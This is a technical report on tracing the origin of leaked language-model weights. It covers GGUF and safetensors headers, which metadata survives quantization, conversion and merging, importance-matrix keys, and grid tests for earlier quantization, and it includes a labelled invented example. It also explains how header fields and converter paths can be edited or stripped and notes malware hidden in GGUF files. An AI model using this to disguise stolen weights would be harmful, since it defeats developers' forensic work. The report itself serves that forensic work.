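# How quantization, format conversion and merging affect the attribution of leaked model weights

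## What a leaked model file contains and how it gets converted

Attributing leaked model weights means trying to establish where a copy of a language model came from when its publisher gives no account of its origin, or gives one that may be false. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's consent, and the developer cannot recall them. People often compress leaked copies to fit ordinary computers, convert them between file formats, expand compressed files again and merge them with other models. Each step alters or discards some evidence of origin. Evidence of which earlier models the weights descend from largely survives, but evidence of the exact version, the developer or the leaker is easier to lose, and some of it was never in the weights.

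### The parts of a model

A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in a few hundred arrays called tensors. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), a study of how compressed models reach their users, counts 339 tensors in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion weights. Every tensor has a name, a shape and a number type. The name usually indicates the tensor's place in the model, such as its layer and its function within that layer. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB.

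A model needs more than its weights to answer a question. A tokenizer splits text into words or fragments of words, called tokens, and replaces each with a number that the model can process. Some tokens stand for control signals instead of text. In Google's Gemma 4, for example, token 1 ends the output and tokens 105 and 106 open and close a turn in the conversation, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. A small program called the chat template assembles messages, tool descriptions and control tokens into the format on which the developer trained the model. Gemma's template is about 250 lines long.

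The tokenizer and the template are useful clues to a model's origin because they reflect a developer's choices. They are also easy to change, since editing a template requires no training. In November 2026, an account on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, rewrote the templates of two models it had uploaded days earlier so that they would print a malicious command (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

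### Safetensors repositories and GGUF files

Developers normally publish a model as a repository, which is a folder of files. The weights are in one or more safetensors files. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation, each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header, followed by the header and then the raw numbers. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and may include free-form notes. Most other information about the model is in separate files, including a configuration file that names the architecture and files for the tokenizer and chat template. Someone who copies only the safetensors files therefore doesn't get most of the information that describes the model.

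GGUF packs all of this into one file. The llama.cpp project, which makes a free program for running language models on ordinary hardware, introduced the format in August 2023, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026). A GGUF file starts with a short header and a table of metadata, followed by a table of tensors and then the weights. One aim of the specification from ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, is to let users load a model without any other file. However, models that accept images or sound usually need a second GGUF file, and NobodyWho points out that converters typically drop the field that marks where a model's written reasoning begins and ends.

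The two formats also differ in how strictly programs read them. A safetensors loader rejects a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that the tensor table points to and, as Düzgün explains, ignore anything after the last tensor. Two GGUF files can therefore hold identical weights but differ in length.

People mostly convert from one format to the other with a script that comes with llama.cpp. According to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp* page, the script reads the configuration and the tokenizer, looks up the architecture in a list of those it supports, renames the tensors, rearranges some of them and writes a single GGUF file. The weights can stay at 16 bits throughout. Compression is a separate step that usually follows.

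### Quantization, dequantization and merging

Quantization compresses the model by replacing each weight with a code of a few bits. It also stores a scale for each small block of codes, which a program uses to calculate approximate values for the original weights. In llama.cpp format names, the number after the Q is the rough number of bits per weight, so Q8_0 uses about 8 and Q4_K_M somewhat more than 4. Because quantization rounds the weights, many different original values end up as the same code. Most formats keep a few sensitive tensors at higher precision.

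Dequantization turns codes and scales back into 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. This returns the file to its old size but does not restore the detail lost in quantization. One ordinary reason to dequantize a model is to train it further. Transformers, the standard software library for working with language models, expands a GGUF file to 32 bits for this purpose, and Hugging Face's *GGUF* page shows how to save the result and convert it back to GGUF. A large file in safetensors format may therefore be a rebuilt copy and not the original.

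Merging combines several existing models into a new one without training. It is usually done by averaging the corresponding tensors of models that share an ancestor, often in proportions that vary by layer. Some merges instead stack layers from several models, which makes the new model deeper than any of its parents. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing model ancestry, describes merging as common, with its own software and following.

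Quantization, format conversion and merging can follow one another in any order. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivation steps from their starting point. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that developers can train a model for a particular quantization format and release it in that format. A low-bit file therefore does not prove that an outsider has handled the weights.

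### Why leaked models circulate in converted form

People quantize models mainly to make the files smaller. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, used llama.cpp to make 13 quantized versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them all on the same five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table gives four rows from the results, with file sizes calculated from the reductions Kurt reports.

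| Format | File size | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 GB | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 69.41 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 69.15 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 65.49 |

At a little over 4 bits per weight, the file is 69% smaller and the mean score hardly changes. Only the smallest version scores clearly lower. The results cover a single small model, but they explain why 4-bit files are so popular, because most users would notice little benefit from the 16-bit original.

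Compression decides whether a private person can run a larger model at all. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would need about 54 GB at 16 bits. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) reports file sizes of 29.0 GB for an 8-bit version and 17.6 GB for one at about 4 bits, and the smaller one ran on a MacBook Pro. GGUF also helps a leaker because a single file is complete, so people who download it don't have to find a matching tokenizer. The Miqu leak of January 2024, for example, was released only as GGUF files.

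Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that the scan found 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7% of the total, holding 2.56 petabytes of weights. One repository often offers the same model at many sizes, so there are more GGUF files than repositories. Liu and Tsai found one repository with 23 quantized versions of a single small model. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reported that GGUF made up roughly 88% of more than 180,000 quantized models on the site in January 2026.

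These figures cover open sharing, most of it legitimate, and include no estimate of how many models leaked, but they do show what a leaked model is likely to go through once hobbyists get hold of it. Liu and Tsai found 61 different publishers behind 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories. The converter, meaning the person or program that made the compressed copy, is usually someone other than the developer. This breaks the chain of authentication, because a developer's cryptographic signature covers only the bytes of the original, not those of a compressed copy. If the converter signs the copy, the signature ties the file to the converter but does not establish which weights went into it.

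### Four questions about origin

People who ask where a model came from may have any of four questions in mind:

- Are these the same weights as those of a known model, apart from the effects of conversion?
- Which models do the weights descend from?
- Who developed the model?
- Who leaked the file, and who converted it?

Suppose a company fine-tunes (further trains) one of Meta's openly available Llama models on its own data. An employee leaks a copy, and a hobbyist quantizes it to 4 bits and posts it. The company is the developer, the employee is the leaker and the hobbyist is the converter. The posted weights match the company's internal model except for rounding, but an analyst who can compare them only with public models will trace them to Llama and may never learn that the company was involved.

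Two people who each say they have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may hold files that do not share a single block of identical codes. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running GGUF models with little memory, calls the phrase "same model" insufficient once several quantizations or conversions of a model exist, and asks researchers to record the exact filename, size, hash, quantization, tokenizer metadata and source.

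Tools that examine weights are designed to determine whether one model is identical to another or descended from it. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returns one of eight verdicts, including exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, likely merge and no match. None of the verdicts identifies a developer or a leaker, and the tool's strongest wording is that the weights are statistically consistent with derivation from a given model. Public records add little. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but the field is optional and the site does not verify it. More than 60% of models there have no documented parent.

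Which model a file descends from and who developed it are separate questions. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued from patterns in the weights that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The dispute was about descent, since nobody doubted that Huawei had released Pangu. With a leaked file, the ancestry can be clear within minutes while the developer's identity still has to be inferred.

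A developer who suspects theft usually checks first whether the leaked model is its own, because it holds the original and can compare the two directly. If the weights match, it will want to know which employee, customer or server the copy came from. A government inspector, working under an agreement that required developers to declare large training runs, would want to know whether a model found in circulation descends from a declared one. If it does not, somebody may have trained it in secret. That conclusion is only as reliable as the collection of models available for comparison, and Bin Adil and Aamir's database covers 37 base models. Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, because the two models share no weights.

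### The kinds of evidence

An analyst with a suspect file generally works from the cheapest evidence to the most demanding:

1. The header, which takes moments to read and may contain a model name, a converter's name and the settings of the conversion. Liu and Tsai needed only the first 8 to 16 MB of each file. Anyone can edit the header, so it provides leads and not proof.
2. Conversion traces, which are the patterns that earlier rounding leaves in the numbers and the choice of quantization type for each tensor. They help to reconstruct what happened to the file, and a distinctive choice can point to a particular converter.
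3. Exact matching. The analyst looks for a published file with the same hash (a short digest of a file's bytes), or repeats the conversion from a candidate original and checks whether the same bytes come out. A match all but settles the question of identity. A failure settles much less, because the same conversion on a different type of processor can produce different bytes.
4. Weight comparison, which measures how similar the numbers are to those of reference models, meaning models of known origin. It tolerates rounding and is the main source of evidence on ancestry.
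5. Planted marks, such as a watermark in the weights or a secret prompt with a prearranged response. Usually only the developer knows what to look for. If the developer gave each recipient a differently marked copy, a surviving mark can narrow down the source of the leak, which ordinary similarity between weights cannot do.
6. Behaviour, meaning the model's answers to chosen prompts. This requires running the model, and similar answers can have innocent causes, such as shared training data. But it can pick up a connection through distillation, where the weights have nothing in common.

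## Reading the file header: which metadata survives conversion

A GGUF header contains both fields that came from the developer and fields that conversion programs and their users added later. An analyst who knows which program writes which field can often tell whether a name or path points to the developer or only to whoever converted the file.

### The file from first byte to last

The specification of the format, ggml's *gguf.md*, gives the order of the parts:

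| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number | 4 bytes | The letters GGUF |
| Version | 4 bytes | 3 in current files |
| Tensor count | 8 bytes | The number of tensors |
| Metadata count | 8 bytes | The number of key-value pairs |
| Key-value table | Varies | Metadata, including the tokenizer and chat template |
| Tensor table | Varies | The name, shape, number type and position of each tensor |
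| Padding | Usually under 32 bytes | Zeros |
| Tensor data | Nearly all of the file | The weights |

Each entry in the key-value table consists of a key, a code for the type of value, and the value. For the key `general.name`, the file contains the number 12 (the length of the key), the key itself, the code 8 for text, the length of the model's name, and the name. Lists are stored in much the same way. The tokenizer's vocabulary is a list that can have more than 100,000 entries, so the tokenizer usually fills most of the header.

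The tensor table lists a code for each tensor's number type. In a typical 4-bit file, most of the large tensors have code 12, which stands for Q4_K, and some have code 14, for Q6_K. An analyst can use these codes to see how the converter compressed each tensor and doesn't need to read any weights.

The version number roughly dates the program that last wrote the file. Version 2 widened most counts from 32 to 64 bits, and version 3 added support for computers that store bytes in the opposite order. A version 1 or 2 file was probably not written by a recent program. A version 3 file can still contain an old model, because quantizing an old file produces a new header.

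The tensor table also determines where the file should end, which is after the farthest tensor and a few zeros of padding. If the file is longer, somebody appended data that programs such as llama.cpp will ignore. Düzgün found a Windows program appended to two models from the same account. One file held the plain program followed by about half a megabyte of filler, and the other held a compressed copy of the same program. Data like this can link two files to one uploader, but it is not evidence of who trained the model. It also disappears at the next quantization, because llama.cpp's quantizing code, *llama-quant.cpp*, writes a new file that contains only the metadata and the tensors.

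A safetensors header holds much less information, mostly just the list of tensors. Free-form notes go in an entry named `__metadata__`, which can hold any pairs of text strings, according to docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software. A developer could put a model name there. In the GPT-2 file that Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* uses as an example, that entry has a single pair, which records only that the tensors are in the PyTorch library's format.

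### Fields that bear on origin

The GGUF specification requires very few general fields, and every field that could name a developer is optional. The most direct ones are `general.name`, `general.author`, `general.organization` and `general.version`. A separate field, `general.quantized_by`, names whoever converted the model. Fields that begin with `general.source` give the web address or other identifier of the model that was converted. `general.base_model.count` gives the number of parent models, and each parent has its own entries for name, organization and address.

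`general.architecture` identifies a model's design, not its developer. GGUF versions of Mistral 7B have `llama` in this field, although Mistral AI developed the model and Meta developed Llama. Other fields give the model's dimensions, including the number of layers (`block_count`), the width of the vectors that pass between layers (`embedding_length`), the number of attention heads and the context length, which is the longest text, in tokens, on which the developer trained the model. If a developer extended the context length of an existing model, the optional field `rope.scaling.original_context_length` may still give the earlier figure.

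The tokenizer fields hold the complete vocabulary in order, the rules for joining fragments into tokens, and the IDs of the control tokens. `tokenizer.ggml.added_tokens` can show which tokens were added after training. The chat template, stored in `tokenizer.chat_template`, may include a default instruction that names a product or company. Newer files can also contain the developer's recommended sampling settings, including the order of the sampling steps, although NobodyWho notes that many files omit the order.

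`general.file_type` gives the main quantization format as a number, such as 15 for Q4_K_M. An analyst can also work out the format from the tensor table.

### What each conversion does to the header

Safetensors files rarely contain a model name, so the conversion script has to find one elsewhere. The metadata module of llama.cpp looks in three places and, for most fields, keeps the first value it finds:

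1. The model card, which is the README file of a Hugging Face repository and can begin with a block of structured fields.
2. The entry `_name_or_path` in the configuration file, unless it contains more than one slash and so looks like a path on somebody's computer.
3. The name of the folder that holds the model.

The person who runs the conversion script can override its metadata with a separate file. llama.cpp's *Metadata Override* (2024) includes a sample that sets the author, organization and quantizer name to made-up values. In the version of the module described here, the override file is the only source for `general.quantized_by`, so the field stays empty unless the person running the script fills it in.

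These rules can produce a wrong name even when nobody intends to mislead. If the configuration of a fine-tuned model still contains its parent's identifier, the script may give the fine-tune the parent's name and organization. The script takes the part of the identifier before the slash as the organization, but that organization may only have reposted the model. For example, Debian's *test_metadata.py*, a test file for the module, includes the identifier `NousResearch/Meta-Llama-3-8B`, although Meta developed this model and Nous Research only reposted it. The rules can also help the analyst, because an internal project name can reach a public file through the folder name. When the card and configuration give no name, a leaked folder called `new-8b` becomes a model called "New 8b".

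The rest of the conversion mostly translates the keys, vocabulary layout and tensor names into GGUF's own. For example, GPT-2's `h.10.ln_1.weight` becomes `blk.10.attn_norm.weight`. The exact result depends on the release of the conversion script. Liu and Tsai converted one model with an old and a new release and got identical tensor data but different metadata.

Quantization changes the header much less. llama.cpp copies every key-value pair from the input file, including keys that other programs added under their own prefixes. It then sets the file type and quantization version, and removes three keys that describe how the input was split across files. Users can change other fields at this point. If they remove layers, the program renumbers the rest and corrects the layer count, so a pruned copy has a different `block_count` from its original.

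llama.cpp refuses to quantize a tensor a second time unless the user adds the option `--allow-requantize`. llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp*, the command-line program for quantization, warns that doing so can severely reduce quality. If the user goes ahead, the program copies the old header again and replaces the file type. A model that went from 8 bits to 4 then has the file type of a 4-bit model, and no field records the 8-bit stage.

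When somebody expands a GGUF file back to safetensors with Transformers, the two commands in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* save only the weights, a configuration with the architecture numbers, and the tokenizer files. Neither writes a model card, so most of the descriptive fields are lost. If somebody later converts the folder to GGUF, the script has to determine the model's name again and may use the folder's name. Hugging Face's example calls the folder `directory`, so a user who copies it exactly could end up with a model named "Directory".

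Merge programs normally read safetensors folders and write a new one. The header of a merged GGUF file therefore comes from the new folder, not from any GGUF versions of the parents. If the new model card lists the parents, llama.cpp copies the list into the base-model fields. No other standard field identifies a file as a merge, so the record depends on whether the person who merged the models filled in the card. The tokenizer and chat template usually come from one parent. Stacking layers raises the layer count, whereas averaging leaves all the architecture numbers unchanged.

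The table shows how the programs described above handle each group of fields. Other software may keep more or fewer fields, especially when converting back to safetensors.

| Field | Safetensors to GGUF | Quantization | Requantization | GGUF to safetensors | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, author, organization | Added | Kept | Kept | Mostly dropped | Rewritten |
| Source and parent models | Added if in the model card | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Rewritten if in the new card |
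| Architecture numbers | Rewritten as GGUF keys | Kept unless the user removes layers | Kept unless the user removes layers | Rewritten as a configuration | Kept, except the layer count in stacked merges |
| Tokenizer | Rewritten | Kept | Kept | Rewritten | Usually kept from one parent |
| Chat template | Kept | Kept | Kept | Usually kept | Usually kept from one parent |
| File type | Added | Rewritten | Rewritten | Dropped | Absent |
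| Importance-matrix keys | Absent | Added if the converter used a matrix | Kept or rewritten | Dropped | Absent |
| Bytes after the last tensor | Absent | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Absent |

### The importance-matrix keys

The most revealing fields in a quantized file often come from an importance matrix. This is a set of statistics, gathered by running the model on sample text, that the quantizer uses to decide which rounding errors matter most. When a converter supplies one, llama.cpp adds up to four keys:

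- `quantize.imatrix.file` is the path of the importance-matrix file, as the converter typed it.
- `quantize.imatrix.dataset` is the name or path of the sample text. If there were several texts, only the first appears.
- `quantize.imatrix.entries_count` is the number of tensors for which the matrix has statistics.
- `quantize.imatrix.chunks_count` is the number of pieces of sample text that went into the matrix.

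The program cuts the two text values off at 127 characters, which is enough for most file paths, and a path often includes the name of a user account. point.free's *Quantizing Gemma 4's MTP drafters*, a blog post on preparing models for release, warns that converters who upload such files publish their usernames, storage system names and folder structure. The 16-bit file from the same process had no such keys. In a study of whether outsiders can reproduce quantized models, Liu and Tsai examined the headers of 198 popular files and found importance-matrix keys in 62.

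These keys are evidence about whoever converted the model, and they point to the developer only if the developer also quantized it. The two text values may come from different people, because the program takes the matrix's path from the command used to quantize the model but reads the name of the sample text from inside the matrix file. Some people who convert models publish their importance matrices, so a hobbyist who downloads one can produce a header with the hobbyist's own path in one field and a stranger's in the other.

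Requantization can mix the records further. If the second converter uses no importance matrix, the first converter's keys stay in the header. Some older matrix files include neither the name of the sample text nor a chunk count. If the second converter uses one of these, llama.cpp replaces the path and the entry count but keeps the earlier text name and chunk count.

A converter may have used an importance matrix even if the header lacks these keys. The keys date from change 6658 to llama.cpp's *quantize* program, so older files lack them. Converters can also delete them. point.free removed the two paths with a standard script, which took 5 to 15 seconds per gibibyte and left the weights unchanged. This procedure leaves the two counts in the header. Since llama.cpp always writes the path and the entry count together, a header with an entry count but no path suggests that somebody removed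 the path.

The sources disagree on whether someone converting a model can stop the program from writing the record. point.free found no option to do so, and the release of *quantize.cpp* described above does not list one, but Liu and Tsai mention an option called `--hide-imatrix`. The most likely explanation is that the sources describe different versions of the program.

### What the format does not record

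GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp release that quantized a file, the compiler that built the program or the processor it ran on. Liu and Tsai explain that `general.quantization_version`, despite its name, gives only the revision of the quantization format. They found the llama.cpp release in the model cards of 19 of the 198 repositories and in none of the headers.

The standard fields in ggml's specification also include no conversion date, no hash of the original weights and no list of the steps applied to the file. A model that was quantized, expanded to 16 bits and quantized again can therefore have the same values in these fields as one quantized only once. The specification has no field for a copy's recipient either. A developer could put a different identifier in `general.uuid` for every customer, but a leaker could easily remove it.

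### How much to trust a header

Anyone can change any of these fields with ordinary tools. llama.cpp's *gguf py*, a package for working with the format, has one script that changes simple values in an existing file and another that makes a copy with fields added, altered or removed. The quantizer can do the same through its `--override-kv` option, which Debian's manual page documents. Its copy mode lets a user change the header without changing the weights.

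Some architecture numbers are harder to fake because the file must still load. The layer count, width and vocabulary size must match the shapes in the tensor table, and those shapes must match the amount of data. To disguise a 32-layer model as a 40-layer one, somebody would have to add tensors as well as edit a number. A file with a false context length, however, will normally load and run. A file with a false `rope.freq_base`, which affects how the model represents token positions, also loads, but the model's answers get worse.

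The tokenizer is fairly reliable for a similar reason. Training ties every token number to particular weights, so a model with another model's vocabulary would mostly produce nonsense. A forger could still rename a few rarely used tokens without anyone noticing. The chat template is much easier to replace, and a well-written substitute may work as well as the original.

The reliable fields, such as dimensions and vocabulary, identify only a family of models. Fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B normally have the same dimensions as Meta's original and nearly the same vocabulary, so an analyst can use these fields to rule out models of other designs but not to tell the fine-tunes apart. The name and organization fields are more specific but less reliable.

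Contradictions within a header deserve attention, but many have innocent causes. The pkg.go.dev documentation for *gguf parser go*, a program that reads GGUF headers, notes that many files have names that do not match their file type. A mismatch between the stated number of weights and the tensor table is more serious, because a standard converter calculates that number from the tensors or checks it against them. The mismatch may mean that somebody edited the header or copied it from another model.

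### An example header

In the earlier example of a leaked fine-tune, suppose the company started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the hobbyist posted the 4-bit copy without comment. The table shows parts of a header the file could have. The company, template wording, paths and chunk count are invented, but the architecture numbers and vocabulary size are the real values for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Field | Value | Interpretation |
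|---|---|---|
| Version | 3 | A current program wrote the file. |
| Tensor count | 292 | This fits 32 layers of nine tensors each, plus four others. |
| `general.architecture` | llama | Several developers use this design. |
| `general.name` | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | The script may have taken the parent's name from the configuration. |
| `general.organization` | Meta Llama | This probably has the same source as the name. |
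| `llama.block_count` | 32 | The number agrees with the tensor table. |
| `llama.embedding_length` | 4096 | The tensor shapes confirm it. |
| `llama.context_length` | 131072 | This matches Llama 3.1 but is easy to edit. |
| `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` | 128,256 entries | The analyst can compare the full list with Meta's. |
| `tokenizer.chat_template` | Includes "You assist dispatchers at Northmoor Freight" | Meta's template has no such line, so somebody added it. |
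| `general.file_type` | 15 | The file is mainly Q4_K_M. |
| `quantize.imatrix.file` | /home/pkoval/imat/nm8b.dat | The converter's username may be pkoval. |
| `quantize.imatrix.dataset` | calib_mix.txt | Whoever made the importance matrix chose this text. |
| `quantize.imatrix.entries_count` | 224 | This is seven tensors in each of 32 layers, as expected. |
| `quantize.imatrix.chunks_count` | 140 | This is the amount of sample text. |
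| Bytes after the last tensor | None | Nobody appended data to this copy. |

The two fields that point to Meta are weak evidence of the file's origin, because the conversion script fills them in automatically and a leftover line in the company's configuration would be enough to produce them. The architecture numbers and the vocabulary are better evidence, but they show only that the model probably belongs to the Llama 3.1 family.

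The line about Northmoor Freight is the best lead to the developer. Northmoor could have trained the model itself or bought it from a supplier. It could also have no connection with the weights, since anyone can add a sentence to Meta's template. The analyst can test part of this by comparing the weights with Meta's published model. If the two differ only by rounding, there was no fine-tuning and only the line in the template is new. If they differ by more, somebody probably trained the model further, and it makes sense to ask Northmoor whether it has a matching original.

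The path points to a different person, pkoval. The letters "nm" in the file name fit Northmoor, which would suggest that pkoval knew the model's origin when preparing the matrix. But pkoval may have received the weights from someone else, and the header doesn't show who took them from the company.

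## Working out which conversions the weights have been through

The weights often preserve more of a file's conversion history than the header does. Rounding leaves a regular pattern in them, and the programs that reorder or rescale tensors follow fixed rules. An analyst can look for signs of these changes and sometimes reverse the reordering or rescaling.

### Rounding one block of weights

llama.cpp quantizes each row of a tensor in short runs called blocks, often of 32 weights. Eight weights are enough to show the arithmetic. In the table below, the smallest weight is −0.060 and the largest is 0.090. A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, from 0 to 15, so the program divides the range of 0.150 into 15 equal steps of 0.010. This step is the block's scale. The program then subtracts the minimum from each weight, divides the result by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, which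 becomes the code.

| Original weight | Steps above the minimum | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 7.3 | 7 | 0.010 | −0.003 |
| −0.060 | 0 | 0 | −0.060 | 0 |
| 0.038 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.040 | +0.002 |
| 0.090 | 15 | 15 | 0.090 | 0 |
| −0.027 | 3.3 | 3 | −0.030 | −0.003 |
| 0.004 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| 0.051 | 11.1 | 11 | 0.050 | −0.001 |
| −0.016 | 4.4 | 4 | −0.020 | −0.004 |

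The file keeps the eight codes, the scale and the minimum. To dequantize the block, a program multiplies each code by the scale and adds the minimum. The typical error here (root mean square) is 0.0026. Any original weight between 0.005 and 0.015 comes back as 0.010, so nobody can recover the original value from the file alone.

llama.cpp's name for this scheme is Q4_1. The simpler Q4_0 stores a scale but no minimum, as Kurt explains, and its codes run from −8 to 7. Zero is therefore always one of the values that a Q4_0 block can hold. The codes for 32 weights take up 16 bytes and the scale another 2, which makes 4.5 bits per weight.

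### Superblocks and mixed types

The k-quants, which have a K in their names, compress the scales as well as the weights. According to *Tensor Encoding Schemes*, a page of llama.cpp's wiki, Q4_K groups eight blocks of 32 weights into a superblock of 256. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, both whole numbers from 0 to 63. The superblock has two 16-bit numbers, one to multiply the scales and one to multiply the minimums. If those numbers were 0.0005 and 0.002, the block in the table would store 20 for its scale (20 × 0.0005 = 0.010) and 30 for the size of its minimum (30 × 0.002 = 0.060). A superblock needs 1,024 bits for codes, 96 for the blocks' scales and minimums and 32 for its own two numbers, so Q4_K also uses 4.5 bits per weight.

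The quantizer searches for the scale, whereas in the example it came directly from the largest and smallest weights. Liu and Tsai describe a search that tries to minimize the error of the whole block, weighted by an importance matrix if the converter supplies one. Two converters can therefore start from the same original and choose the same format but end up with different scales and codes.

A file labelled Q4_K_M contains several quantization types. In llama.cpp's code, Q4_K is the default, but the output tensor, which turns the model's final state into scores for each token, gets Q6_K. The attention-value and `ffn_down` tensors also get Q6_K in about half of the layers, namely the first eighth, the last eighth and every third layer in between. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 0 to 3, layers 28 to 31, and every third layer from 6 to 27.

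These rules put 193 of Llama-3.1-8B's 292 tensors in Q4_K and 33 in Q6_K, and leave the other 66 unquantized. Most of the 66 are norm tensors, short lists of multipliers that keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range. The Q6_K tensors raise the average for Kurt's Q4_K_M file to about 4.9 bits per weight.

The mixture of quantization types is a useful clue because it depends on the preset, the architecture and the converter's choices. Q4_K_S, for example, gives Q5_K to the early attention-value and `ffn_down` tensors, so an analyst can recognize this preset even if somebody has changed the file type in the header. Models with exactly eight experts (alternative sub-networks within a layer) get Q8_0 for their attention-value and attention-key tensors. The `--pure` option, listed in Debian's manual page, turns the mixing off.

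Some converters depart from the presets. Liu and Tsai found that the Hugging Face account bartowski kept certain tensors of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models at 32 bits and raised others to Q5_K, Q6_K or Q8_0. Between 75 and 100 tensors in each model differed from the standard Q4_K_M. The same account used a different recipe for IBM's Granite, where 100 of 363 tensors differed from the preset. An analyst trying to link a file to a converter should therefore compare it with that converter's other files for the same architecture. A match suggests who converted the file but doesn't prove it, since anyone can copy a recipe from a published header.

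### How large the rounding error is

Kurt gives the standard approximation for the error. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighbouring grid values, the error is spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. Its variance is the square of the step divided by 12, so the typical error is the step divided by √12 (about 3.46). For the example block this gives 0.0029, close to the actual 0.0026.

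Expressing the step as a share of the standard deviation of the tensor's weights makes models easier to compare. Liu and Tsai measured this by changing codes by one and recording how far the restored weights moved. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the median move was about 0.27 standard deviations for Q4_K. The typical error is therefore about 0.27/√12, or 0.08 standard deviations.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same step. If weights follow a bell curve, a block of 32 spans about 4.1 standard deviations on average, and dividing that span into 15 steps makes each one about 0.28 standard deviations. Adding a bit gives 31 steps instead of 15, which roughly halves the error, and removing a bit roughly doubles it. Liu and Tsai measured the steps for Q4_K, Q5_K and Q6_K in the table, and those for Q3_K and Q8_0 are estimates from the bell curve.

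| Type | Weights per block | Stores a minimum | Step, in standard deviations | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3_K | 16 | No | 0.52 (estimate) | 0.15 |
| Q4_K | 32 | Yes | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Q5_K | 32 | Yes | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Q6_K | 16 | No | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Q8_0 | 32 | No | 0.02 (estimate) | 0.005 |

These figures are a good guide to what rounding can explain, but they won't fit every file exactly. They come from one small model, step sizes vary from block to block, and using an importance matrix increases the error in some weights to reduce it in others. Even at 4 bits, the variance of the error is less than 1% of the variance of the weights, so similarity scores stay close to 1. If a Q4_K_M file differs from its supposed original by several times the expected amount, something other than rounding must have changed it, such as further training.

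### Finding an earlier quantization in a 16-bit file

Dequantization leaves the weights on their grid. In the example block, every restored weight is a whole multiple of 0.010. A real block rebuilt from Q4_K has 32 weights but at most 16 different values, all evenly spaced. Most recent models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and a calculation from its precision suggests that 32 unquantized weights in this format will usually have 31 or 32 different values.

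This suggests a test for whether a large safetensors file is an original or a rebuilt copy. It follows from the arithmetic of the formats and not from published trials, so an analyst should first try it on files with a known history:

1. Divide each row of a tensor into blocks of 32 weights and count the different values in each. If almost every block has 16 or fewer, the tensor has probably been through a 4-bit format.
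2. Find the smallest gap between values in a block and check whether the other gaps are whole multiples of it.
3. Repeat the count with the block boundaries moved by 16 weights. The new blocks straddle two grids, so the number of different values should rise.
4. Look for the details of a particular format. A Q4_0 grid always includes zero. In Q4_K, the eight steps within each run of 256 weights are all whole multiples of one number. Q6_K has a new grid every 16 weights.

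An accidental match is extremely unlikely. A weight unrelated to a given grid has about a one in five chance of lying within a tenth of a step of a grid value. The chance that 30 such weights in one block all lie that close is about 1 in 10²¹, and a typical tensor in an 8-billion-weight model has hundreds of thousands of blocks.

Counting distinct values does not work above 4 bits. A Q8_0 block has 32 weights and 255 possible values, so few weights share a value, and the analyst has to rely on the even spacing between values. Of the two common 16-bit formats, F16 keeps 10 bits after the leading digit of each number and bfloat16 keeps 7. Saving a rebuilt Q8_0 model in bfloat16 can therefore move the largest weights by up to half the spacing, which hides the pattern among them. Smaller weights move little enough that the pattern still shows, and the spacing of 4-bit values remains visible in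 either format.

The same difference in precision reveals conversions between the two 16-bit formats. Nearly every bfloat16 weight fits into F16 exactly, with its last three bits set to zero. If all the weights in an F16 file end in three zero bits, the model was almost certainly stored in bfloat16 before. An analyst can then convert the file back to bfloat16 and may recover the developer's exact numbers.

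If the test succeeds on every tensor, it can also show which quantization preset was used. Suppose somebody expands the 4-bit Northmoor file from the earlier example into a safetensors folder and discards the header. The analyst would find Q4_K grids in 193 tensors and Q6_K grids in 33, with the Q6_K grids in the layers where the Q4_K_M preset uses Q6_K. The folder must then descend from a Q4_K_M file, and nobody should present it as the company's original. The analyst cannot tell from the grids who made the Q4_K_M file.

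### When the grid disappears

Further training moves each weight by a different amount, and the larger these changes are relative to the step, the more they blur the grid. Cosine similarity is a common measure of change, and equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Bin Adil and Aamir report scores of 0.99 and above between fine-tunes of the same base model. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.14 standard deviations, about half of a Q4_K step, and a score of 0.9999 corresponds to 0.014, about a twentieth of a step.

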